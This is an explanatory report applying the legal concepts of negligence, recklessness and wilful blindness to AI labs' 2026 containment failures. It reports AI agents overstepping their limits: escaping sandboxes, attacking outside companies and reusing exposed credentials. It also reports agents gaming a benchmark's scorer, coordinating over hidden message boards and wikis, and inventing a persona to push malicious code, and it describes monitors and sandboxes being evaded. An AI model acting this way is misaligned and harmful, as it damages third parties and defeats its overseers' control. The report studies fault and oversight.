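# Negligent or reckless? Judging an AI lab's state of mind after a containment failure

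## What the law means by negligence, recklessness and knowledge

Before a company releases an advanced AI model, it needs to know what the model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer systems. The surest way to find out is to let the model try. Developers do this in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for training or testing a model, which should stop the model's actions from affecting anything outside. The sandbox is one part of containment, the technical and organisational measures meant to keep an AI system from acting outside its assigned environment. Other measures include monitoring and the sign-off a team needs before a test run. A containment failure happens when these measures fail and the system acts outside its environment, for instance on another company's computers. Containment risk is the chance of such a failure together with the harm that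 would follow.

In the best-known containment failure of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After such an event, investigators can ask whether the developer was negligent or reckless. Roughly speaking, negligence means failing to see a danger one should have seen, and recklessness means seeing the danger and going ahead without good reason. The state of mind that the law requires for a given offence or degree of fault is called mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind".

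Lawyers had begun to apply these ideas to AI developers before 2026. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine researchers who prompt a model to write a computer worm in order to measure the model's abilities. The worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. They think the company could plausibly be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, but note that there is little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models. They call the example "careless development". Whether carelessness is the right word depends on what the researchers knew about the weakness when they started the test, which the example doesn't specify.

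### Four levels of fault in criminal law

US discussions of these terms usually start from section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Code is not itself law. H2O's *MPC culpability definitions*, part of an open legal casebook, explains that the drafters wanted legislatures to replace old words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined terms. Some legislatures did so. New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* enacts the same four terms, as does New Jersey's criminal code.

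The *Model Penal Code*, as excerpted by UMKC School of Law, defines four states of mind, from most to least blameworthy. A person acts purposely if their "conscious object" is to cause the result. They act knowingly with regard to a result if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they fail to notice such a risk when they should have.

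Knowledge is the term most likely to mislead, because in ordinary speech a person can "know" that something might happen. In the law of fault, knowledge of a result (or, in English terms, oblique intent) requires virtual certainty. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) repeats an example from the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, in which someone puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The bomber does not want the passengers to die but is virtually certain that they will if the bomb goes off. An executive who "knew the model might get out" was aware of a risk, which is characteristic of recklessness but not enough to establish it.

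There are four ingredients in all.

- **Awareness.** The person must actually have had the risk in mind and gone on regardless.
- **A substantial risk.** The Code gives no percentage, and a small chance of a very large harm may qualify.
- **No justification.** Surgeons take substantial risks with their patients' lives every day, and do so properly, because the operation is worth it.
- **Gross deviation.** Disregarding the risk must depart grossly from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in the same situation, given the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the person who acted.

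In this report, *knowing acceptance* means a decision to proceed by people who were aware of the containment risk. Knowing acceptance is reckless only if the risk was also substantial and unjustifiable, and taking it was a gross deviation from proper conduct. Much of the argument about AI laboratories concerns these further conditions rather than awareness.

Negligence under the Code also requires a gross deviation, measured against the care a reasonable person would take, so criminal negligence is much worse than the ordinary negligence that is enough to lose a civil lawsuit. When a criminal statute does not specify a state of mind, the Code's default is to require purpose, knowledge or recklessness. Many offences can therefore be committed recklessly but not negligently.

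### Reasonable care and its arithmetic

Tort law, the law of civil claims for injury, starts from a lower threshold. Its principles come mostly from court decisions, which the American Law Institute summarises in volumes called Restatements. H2O's *Breach of Duty* quotes section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, under which a person is negligent if he or she "does not exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances". The primary factors are the likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of taking precautions. The definition does not depend on whether the person noticed the risk, so a developer who never thought of an escape is as negligent as one who worried about it if both left out the same reasonable precaution.

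The best-known way of weighing the three factors comes from Learned Hand, a judge on the federal appeals court in New York. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, was dealing with a barge, the *Anna C*, that had been lying at a Manhattan pier in January 1944 with a cargo of flour. Men from a tug that had come to fetch a different barge nearby readjusted the mooring lines; the *Anna C* then broke adrift and sank. Her attendant had gone ashore. Was the barge's owner partly to blame for leaving her unattended? Hand reasoned that every vessel breaks loose now and then, and is a menace to those around her when she does, so the owner's duty depends on the probability of a breakaway (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take the precaution is negligent when

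B < P × L.

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

The same calculation applies to a sandbox. Suppose a laboratory is about to test a model that has a 2% chance of escaping per run. An escape would cost other people $50 million. An extra layer of isolation would prevent it and cost $200,000 for the run. Then P × L is 0.02 × $50 million, or $1 million. That is five times the burden, so leaving out the extra layer is negligent.

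The margin matters because nobody will have figures this exact. With the same loss and price, the precaution is worthwhile unless the chance of escape falls below $200,000 ÷ $50 million, or 0.4%. At a 2% chance, an extra layer that removes only half the risk still saves $500,000 in expected loss, and it pays for itself as long as it removes more than a fifth. An investigator who could show only that the chance was between 1% and 5% would reach the same verdict throughout that range, but one who could narrow it only to between 0.1% and 2% could not reach a verdict, because the threshold of 0.4% falls inside that range.

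Perry (2024) objects that the formula, as conventionally applied, leaves out costs that a precaution imposes on third parties. In Perry's example, slowing a bus costs $50 by the usual calculation and spares pedestrians a risk worth $500, so failing to slow down is negligent. But if the passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, and their delay costs patients $480, the true cost of slowing down is $530, and the law requires a precaution that makes society worse off. A laboratory could make a similar argument if the $200,000 precaution also held up safety research worth $900,000 to the public, because the full cost would then be $1.1 million against a benefit of $1 million. That argument fails on the traditional test, which does not count the wider cost. It may have a better chance under the criminal definition of recklessness, where the purpose of the conduct bears on whether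 taking the risk was a gross deviation.

Courts consider more than arithmetic. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, and typically impose no liability for an injury that nobody could have foreseen. A laboratory that publishes warnings about escaping models will find it hard to argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

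### Between carelessness and intent

Tort law defines recklessness differently from criminal law. Rapp (2008), in *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, calls the tort standard one of the murkiest in the field. Section 2 of the Restatement (Third), in the 2005 final draft that Rapp quotes, sets two requirements. First, the person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone else in the same position. Second, taking the precaution must be so small a burden, relative to the size of the risk, that failing to take it shows indifference.

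Both parts depart from the Model Penal Code. A person who never drew the obvious conclusion from the facts may be reckless under section 2 but is at most negligent under the Code. The Restatement's drafters also shifted the emphasis from the size of the risk to the ease of preventing it. Critics whom Rapp follows point out that someone who creates a tiny risk, and could have removed it very easily, might then count as reckless without any of the callousness that people associate with the word. Rapp expected many courts to refuse to follow the Restatement.

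Rapp's deeper objection is that people do not process risk the way the definitions presume. They are over-optimistic, and the line between conscious and unconscious choice is blurred, so there may be no clear answer to whether someone "consciously disregarded" a risk. This objection is serious for drivers and athletes but weaker for an organisation that writes down its risk estimates, although those estimates can also be over-optimistic.

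Some courts equate gross negligence with recklessness, and others treat it as less serious. California's settled definition is either a "want of even scant care" or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court of Santa Barbara County* (2007), which arose from the drowning of Katie Janeway, a 14-year-old with developmental disabilities, at a city summer camp. Her mother had signed a form releasing the city from liability for "any negligent act", but the form did not protect the city against a claim of gross negligence, according to the National Sea Grant Law Center's *City's Liability Waiver Invalid*. California's definition depends on how far the conduct fell short, and the defendant need not have been aware of the risk. Courts elsewhere may require proof of awareness.

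### Not wanting to know

When a legal definition depends on awareness, people have a reason to stay unaware. The law addresses this with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which applies when someone believes a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. The leading American statement of the doctrine is in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011, available on FindLaw). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, chose a deep fryer that the French company SEB sold in a foreign market without US patent markings, bought it, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check its product for patent problems without disclosing that the design was a copy, and the lawyer found none.

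The offence in question, inducing others to infringe a patent, required knowledge. A lower court had found it enough that Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk that a patent existed. The Supreme Court rejected that test because it would have treated something close to recklessness as knowledge. It held that a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha still lost, largely because it had withheld information from its own lawyer. A laboratory that ordered an outside review of its sandbox but withheld the one detail likely to produce an unfavourable finding would look uncomfortably similar.

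This was a civil case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) observed that the ruling might apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. The Court's test is stricter than the Model Penal Code's. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. The Code does not require that the person deliberately avoided learning the truth.

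### The English test

Under English law, a person could once be reckless without being aware of the risk. Under a 1981 decision, *Caldwell*, it was enough to give no thought to a risk that would have been obvious to a reasonable person. That changed with *R v G* (2003), a case about two boys aged 11 and 12. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 Interactive key cases*, they lit some newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left, expecting the paper to burn itself out on the concrete. The fire spread and did £1 million of damage. Neither boy had appreciated the risk. The House of Lords, then the highest court, overruled *Caldwell* and held that defendants are reckless only if they are aware of the risk.

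Under the current English rule, as stated in the Crown Prosecution Service's *Criminal Damage* guidance, a person is reckless about a result if they are aware of a risk that it will occur and taking that risk is unreasonable in the circumstances known to them. The risk need not be substantial, so a small one is enough if there was no good reason to take it. This makes the English test easier to satisfy than the American one on the size of the risk, but not on awareness of it.

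Some feared that a subjective test would let guilty people go free by claiming they had not thought about the risk. Lord Bingham, in the main speech in *R v G*, did not accept this. Ashton gives a practical reason to agree with him: the more obvious a consequence was, the harder it is to believe a defendant who denies having foreseen it. A court could believe two schoolboys who said they had not foreseen what a fire would do, but it would find the same kind of denial harder to believe from engineers whose job is to test whether a model can break into computers.

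### One run, several states of mind

In the invented laboratory, the chance of escape is 2%, the loss would be $50 million, and the precaution of extra isolation costs $200,000. A single manager decides to go ahead without the precaution, the model escapes, and another company bears the loss. Whose knowledge counts when many people share the decision is a separate difficulty. Only the manager's state of mind changes between versions of the example, while the conduct and the damage stay the same.

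In the mildest version, the manager never considered that the model might get out, and nobody had raised the possibility. The expected loss is still $1 million and the precaution would still have cost $200,000, so this is negligence in tort. It is criminal negligence only if failing to notice the danger was a gross deviation from reasonable care. The five-to-one ratio is evidence of that but does not prove it. A California jury might also find gross negligence if it thought the omission extreme enough.

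Now suppose the manager had read a memo from the safety team containing the 2% figure, believed it, and gone ahead to save the money. This is knowing acceptance, and probably recklessness under the Model Penal Code, because the manager was aware of the risk, the possible loss was large, and saving $200,000 does not justify exposing strangers to an expected loss of $1 million. A prosecutor would still have to persuade a jury that the deviation was gross. In England, being aware of the risk and having no good reason to take it would meet the definition of recklessness.

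Civil courts could reach different conclusions about the same memo. According to Shouse Law Group, a California law firm, recklessness in that state means knowing that harm was *highly probable*, and a 2% chance does not meet that standard. Under the Restatement (Third), the parties would argue over whether a burden equal to a fifth of the expected loss is "so slight" that failing to take the precaution shows indifference. If the precaution had cost $2,000, there would be little doubt that the burden was that slight.

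A manager who sincerely believed that another safeguard had reduced the risk may be negligent rather than reckless. Suppose the manager had read the memo but honestly thought that a later repair had cut the chance of escape to 0.1%. On that belief, P × L is $50,000, less than the cost of the precaution, so the manager did not consciously disregard an unjustifiable risk. But if the belief was careless, because one telephone call would have shown that nobody had made the repair, the manager was still negligent.

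In another version, the manager strongly suspects that the memo reports a serious weakness and tells the safety team not to send it until the run is over. This is wilful blindness, so the law treats the manager as knowing of the 2% risk reported in the memo. The manager is still only reckless, like the colleague who read the memo, because knowing of a 2% risk is not the same as knowing that the model will escape.

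An average escape rate of 2% per run does not give a manager knowledge that a particular run will cause harm. A manager who learned that the isolation was switched off for tonight's run, and that this model had used the same opening every time it was there, would face a near-certain escape. A long series of runs can also make an escape nearly certain. At 2% each, the chance of at least one escape is about 64% over 50 runs and about 98% over 200. Someone who approves 200 runs at once is close to certain that an escape will happen, though not when. Whether that is "practically certain" in the Code's sense depends on whether the relevant conduct is one run or the whole programme, which the definition does not specify.

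Purpose is the most culpable state of mind, and it does not depend on probability. If the manager wanted the model to break into a competitor's network, the 2% chance is no defence. Ashton cites an assassin who fires from so far away that a hit is unlikely. If the shot kills, the killing is still intended.

### What turns on the label

Even when a lab's state of mind is clear, a prosecutor needs an offence that fits the facts. Reckless criminal damage in England carries up to ten years in prison. But the Crown Prosecution Service says that changing a computer's contents is not criminal damage unless it impairs the machine's physical condition, so an escaped model that altered or deleted data would fall under computer misuse law instead. Tort law has a similar limit because the Restatement definitions developed around physical harm, and a victim who lost only stolen data and staff time may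 have trouble fitting a claim within them.

In a civil suit, the victim of negligence recovers compensation. Recklessness can add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Rapp notes that the US Supreme Court has indicated a ceiling of about nine times the compensation, or $450 million on a $50 million loss, though the Court has also suggested that the limit may be nearer one to one where compensation is already large. Recklessness can also remove a defense. Some states keep the old rule that a careless victim recovers nothing, but a reckless defendant cannot invoke it. In those states, a reckless laboratory could not use the rule to avoid paying a company its model broke into, even if the company's security was poor.

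Rapp reports that most liability insurance policies cover both negligent and reckless harm but exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. The laboratory whose manager read the memo would probably still be insured for the compensation, but the one whose manager knew that the model would get out might not be. Under strict liability, which makes a party pay regardless of fault, the laboratory would owe compensation in every version of the case.

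The standard of proof also depends on what is at stake. An ordinary civil claim must be proved by a preponderance of the evidence, which means it is more likely true than not. Punitive damages in California require clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, and the conduct must also be "despicable". A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose the only evidence about the manager is a server log that makes it about 70% likely that he or she opened the memo. That is enough for a civil court to find that the manager knew of the risk, but it would probably not support punitive damages and should not support a conviction.

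## The containment failures of 2026 and who knew what, when

At OpenAI, several teams each saw part of what was happening over about ten weeks, whereas in the invented laboratory the answer depended on whether one manager had read a memo. Most of the public record comes from OpenAI. On 26 August 2026 it published a technical report that lists the main events by date and time, along with a summary of the findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

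The intrusion began during tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, a model must exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, to measure the most they could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

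OpenAI ran these models as agents, copies that work through tasks using software tools. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access. But the agents shared a package server, an internal service for installing software, which could reach the internet. OpenAI says it designed the controls around the sandboxes to address unauthorised outbound traffic, among other risks, and that the controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. It had therefore considered this kind of failure, at least in general terms, before the incident.

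### OpenAI's timeline

The table is based on OpenAI's technical report. The middle column describes what the agents did, much of which OpenAI reconstructed afterwards. The right column lists only what staff saw or decided at the time.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What staff saw and decided |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent could not finish a spreadsheet task without the internet. It tried to get out through the package server and failed. | No observation on record. |
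| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes for one another on the server, at first to ask for a missing file. | No observation on record. |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server. | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some disallowed internet access. No decision on record. |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the server. Agents also scanned the internal network. | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
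| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made the server unavailable. | Responders found an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. |
| 5–6 July | | Staff rebuilt the server, withdrew the login that the agents had shared, blocked the weak points they knew of and reported the flaw to the software's developer. |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations. |
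| 8–13 July | Agents got back onto the internet, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face. | No observation on record at OpenAI. |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced an intrusion. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | Agents took control of an OpenAI research cluster. | An alert at 12:03 UTC led responders to ExploitGym. They began stopping the runs at 17:37. |
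| 20 July | | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, connected the two incidents and told Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its models' role publicly. |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the internal model's family by 23 July, ended all training and use of the model itself on 25 July, and shut down one overlooked version on 29 July. |

### What staff knew before the restart

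The decision to resume testing on 7 July matters most for the later arguments. By then, people at OpenAI had seen warning signs at least three times.

The first was in late May. OpenAI does not name the team that saw the message-board activity or say whom the team told, and it is unclear how much the team saw. On 26 May, during unrelated research, agents found the access tokens of six Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, but it means agents were using other people's Hugging Face credentials six weeks earlier. OpenAI does not say when its staff learned of this.

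The alert of 27 June is harder to interpret. OpenAI writes that responders linked the scanning to an evaluation that was using the package server as an improvised message board and as a way into the rest of the network. But it writes that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the board or why communication between agents mattered. Both statements can be true. The responders may not have passed on what they found, which would mean some employees knew about the board ten days before the restart. Or OpenAI may have described the June activity using what it learned later, and then the only people known to have seen the board are the team from May. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue.

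By 5 July everyone handling the incident must have known that agents had taken over an internal server. The repairs closed the route the agents had used to gain administrator access, and the rebuild happened to wipe the message board. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on 6 July, but another succeeded at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The agents then exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI says that when testing resumed, it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containment.

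Outside investigators confirm the date of the restart but not the reasoning behind it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI approved new experiments on 7 July after pausing a number of evaluations. The investigation's scope included the agents' behaviour but excluded the company's decisions, so the account of what staff knew relies on OpenAI's statements.

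OpenAI's two August documents differ slightly on whether the company should have acted sooner on the early signs. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the post published the same day says they "should have". The post also says that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

Another gap was that OpenAI did not run its automated monitors on these evaluations. The monitors check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and the company was already using them on many training runs and most internal coding work. It later estimated that its current, improved version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That does not show that the monitors available in early July would have done as well.

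OpenAI may have had an even earlier warning. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that, one day before the disclosure, OpenAI had described pausing a pre-release model that escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Fortune (2026) reported that the same model later attacked Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had not given the dates of the earlier escapes. OpenAI's August report does not make that connection. If it was the same model and the escapes came before 7 July, OpenAI would have known before the restart that this model could get out of a sandbox.

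### The size of the intrusion

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. About 700 of the agents that did took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% participated. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the internal research model.

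According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also obtained credentials for the company's databases and its internal messaging platform. Hugging Face detected the activity itself and had shut the agents out by 13 July. In a 28 July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

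Agents had already taken over OpenAI's package server in June, and from 13 to 19 July they attacked the company's internal network again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July a second internal model found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator login. This activity finally led OpenAI to stop the tests, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

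The agents were trying to cheat, and many of their tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without solving anything, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained flags. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

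### Misconfigured tests at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, affecting three outside organisations. The earliest dated from April, so the break-ins had gone unnoticed for up to three months.

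These models could reach the internet without defeating a sandbox, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside testing firm that hosted the tests, had left the machines connected. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into that company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the systems were real and carried on. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the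 target was real.

Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the review. It began the review on 23 July, halted its cyber evaluations that day, identified all three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The evidence was already in the test transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet connections beforehand, or monitoring the logs as the tests ran, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. By the two companies' own accounts, OpenAI staff saw warning signs but did not understand them, while Anthropic staff did not look at the records that contained the evidence.

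Irregular's environment also caused problems for other clients. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that Irregular had told it on 29 July of a similar case, in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. Meta later said, as quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), that a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given one of its models internet access, and that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Irregular replied that this was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed and did not involve a sandbox escape. Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026).

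A letter to Meta's chief executive from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) describes the same event in stronger terms, saying that the model "conducted an autonomous attack". It identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August. Both accounts say that the test had internet access by mistake and that the model broke into a real system. Meta's statement emphasises the contractor's error, while the senator questions Meta's own safeguards and how it authorises tests with reduced protections.

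Unlike in all of these cases, the UK government's AI Security Institute provided internet access on purpose in its test, so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. The evaluation started on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to a dated log of such incidents kept by the software developer Willison (2026), the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts, most of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to persuade the maintainers of a public software project to accept malicious code, and invented a second person to vouch for it. The institute reported that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real-world harm. It detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour.

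The case involving a model from the Chinese company Moonshot also happened during an outside test. Frontier Security, a US research firm, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox developed by the UK institute, according to a Reuters story carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration flaw and records no direct harm. Moonshot did not build the sandbox, so questions about who knew of its weakness apply to the institute and Frontier Security before they apply to Moonshot.

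### Incidents that outsiders made public

Other cases became public only because someone outside the company found them or asked about them. Google's models broke into three companies' systems in May, again during tests run by Irregular. Willison records that Google knew by July but confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had contacted it. Google said it had considered disclosure unnecessary because its models caused no harm and ended each intrusion after identifying the company as real.

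In early September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had been using public wikis to exchange messages. According to Fortune (2026), this went on for about two months on one of them, a largely dormant German programming wiki. TechRadar reported that OpenAI called this misalignment similar to that in the Hugging Face breach, and said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Soon afterwards, three of the same researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Wikimedia Foundation then checked its sites and found edits by OpenAI agents that appear to have begun on 12 May.

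These reports extend the period in which OpenAI's agents were acting outside their assigned environments, but they do not establish when OpenAI found out. U.S. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had already written to the company after the Hugging Face incident to ask whether it knew of similar cases. According to Fortune, Ryan says OpenAI refused to answer.

### OpenAI's incident of 20 September

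Two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, another OpenAI model got out of a training sandbox. The harm was slight, but the case is useful because OpenAI had written down its assumptions beforehand. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) describes the incident, drawing on OpenAI's own report. The model's task was to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the model found a network service that OpenAI had left reachable and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. It first asked for the capital of France as a test, and after getting an answer it sent 18 more questions. Four of them asked how to search the web, fetch websites or find another way out.

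This time OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it ought to have been stopped. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

Before the run, OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a written argument for why an experiment can proceed safely. In it, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and the second held for this run but not in general. When OpenAI went back through its logs, it found other internet requests that the monitor had rated as less serious than they were. The monitor had classified some of these as failures because the reply contained nothing useful, even though any reply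 meant that the model had reached the internet. A separate detector for unusual network traffic had a setting that excluded the environment where the run took place.

OpenAI paused all training, testing and other use involving tools for its most capable models. It also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped. Training had already penalised the model for this behaviour, but that had not been enough to prevent it.

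## The case that going ahead was reckless

The case for recklessness rests mainly on OpenAI's decision to resume its cyber evaluations on 7 July, two days after it found that agents had taken over one of its servers. Under the Model Penal Code, that decision was reckless if OpenAI was aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and if going ahead was a gross deviation from proper conduct.

A good deal of evidence bears on whether OpenAI was aware of the risk. Staff had seen warning signs in May and June, before they found the server takeover. OpenAI then went back to measuring how well its models could break into computers, mostly with a model it had trained to be persistent.

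The same events make it hard to call the risk small. A developer whose models have never left their sandbox can argue about whether the chance is 0.1% or 2%, but OpenAI had just finished cleaning up after a failure. The purpose of the tests also does little to justify going ahead. Finding out whether a model can carry out cyberattacks is a good reason to run such a test at some point, but not before staff have worked out what went wrong last time. Waiting would have delayed OpenAI by some days or weeks, whereas going ahead put companies at risk without their agreement.

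OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. This alone is weak evidence of recklessness, because a test of the most a model can do has to run without them. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the software developer Laurie Voss (2026) repeats the common defence that removing the brakes for a crash test does not make the crash a crime. But this defence does not cover the automated monitors that OpenAI left off, which could have alerted staff without lowering the model's score. A crash test without brakes also relies on a barrier to stop the car. OpenAI had learned that agents could get through its containment, and had repaired only the weak points it knew about.

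### What ExploitGym had shown by May

OpenAI also had a published warning of sorts. In May 2026, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presented the benchmark that OpenAI would be running in July. Two of its authors worked at OpenAI, and others came from Anthropic, Google and four academic institutions.

Each task assigns the agent one known flaw and an input that triggers it. A captured flag counts as a success only if an AI judge, reading the full record of the attempt, finds that the agent used the assigned flaw. Agents often captured flags by some other route. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so for 90 of its 210 flags (43%), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for 69 of 226, and the older GPT-5.4 for 11 of 65.

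Wang and colleagues read the records and found two patterns. Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw close to the assigned one and switched to it. More rarely, it concluded that the assigned flaw was impossible to exploit and looked for a new way in. The second pattern is more worrying in hindsight, because most of the tasks the July agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

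Voss goes too far in writing that OpenAI "co-authored a paper predicting exactly this behavior". The agents in that paper exploited flaws they had not been assigned, but those flaws were in the target software, which they had permission to attack. Wang and colleagues report no case of an agent attacking the systems that ran the test, let alone another company's.

Some of the paper's less quoted results are better evidence of notice. In the Linux tasks, the agent could reach the flag only by breaking out of a small sandbox inside the target machine. GPT-5.5 did this 22 times by the assigned route with the standard defences off, and 8 of those attacks still worked with the defences on. By May, then, OpenAI had evidence that a model weaker than the one it tested in July could get out of some sandboxes when asked to. The researchers also restricted the agents' network access, partly for security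 and partly to stop them from cheating by searching the web. They found that GPT-5.5 couldn't make any progress towards an attack with the production filters on, and that in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used a single tool.

Part of the paper also supports the defence. Its network rules blocked most outside addresses but let agents install software packages from an approved list of sources. OpenAI's setup in July was broadly similar, with a package server as the only link to the outside. In May, a careful engineer could have regarded that as normal practice for this benchmark. That view is much harder to justify after 5 July, when OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the package server.

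It is also unclear who had read the paper. According to Wang and colleagues, the academics designed the benchmark and the methods, while the companies gave feedback, provided access to models and helped to run some experiments. Two OpenAI employees certainly knew the results, but that does not show that the people who approved the July restart knew them. As evidence of notice, the paper therefore mostly helps to prove what a reasonable developer should have expected, while the events of May to July come closer to proving what particular people knew.

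### The federal hacking statute

Even if the restart was reckless, a prosecutor would need an offence to charge. The obvious candidate is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), the main federal law against hacking. In August 2026, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argued in *AI Gone Rogue* that the Act might apply, because running a highly capable model on hacking tasks with its safeguards deliberately off and some connection to the internet could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk. They add that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

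The Act contains several offences with different mental requirements. These are the ones closest to the facts:

| Offence | Access to the computer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentional and unauthorised | Obtaining information |
| (a)(4) | Knowing and unauthorised, with intent to defraud | Obtaining something of value |
| (a)(5)(A) | Not required | Intentional damage, by knowingly transmitting a program or command |
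| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional and unauthorised | Reckless damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional and unauthorised | Damage and loss, with no further fault |

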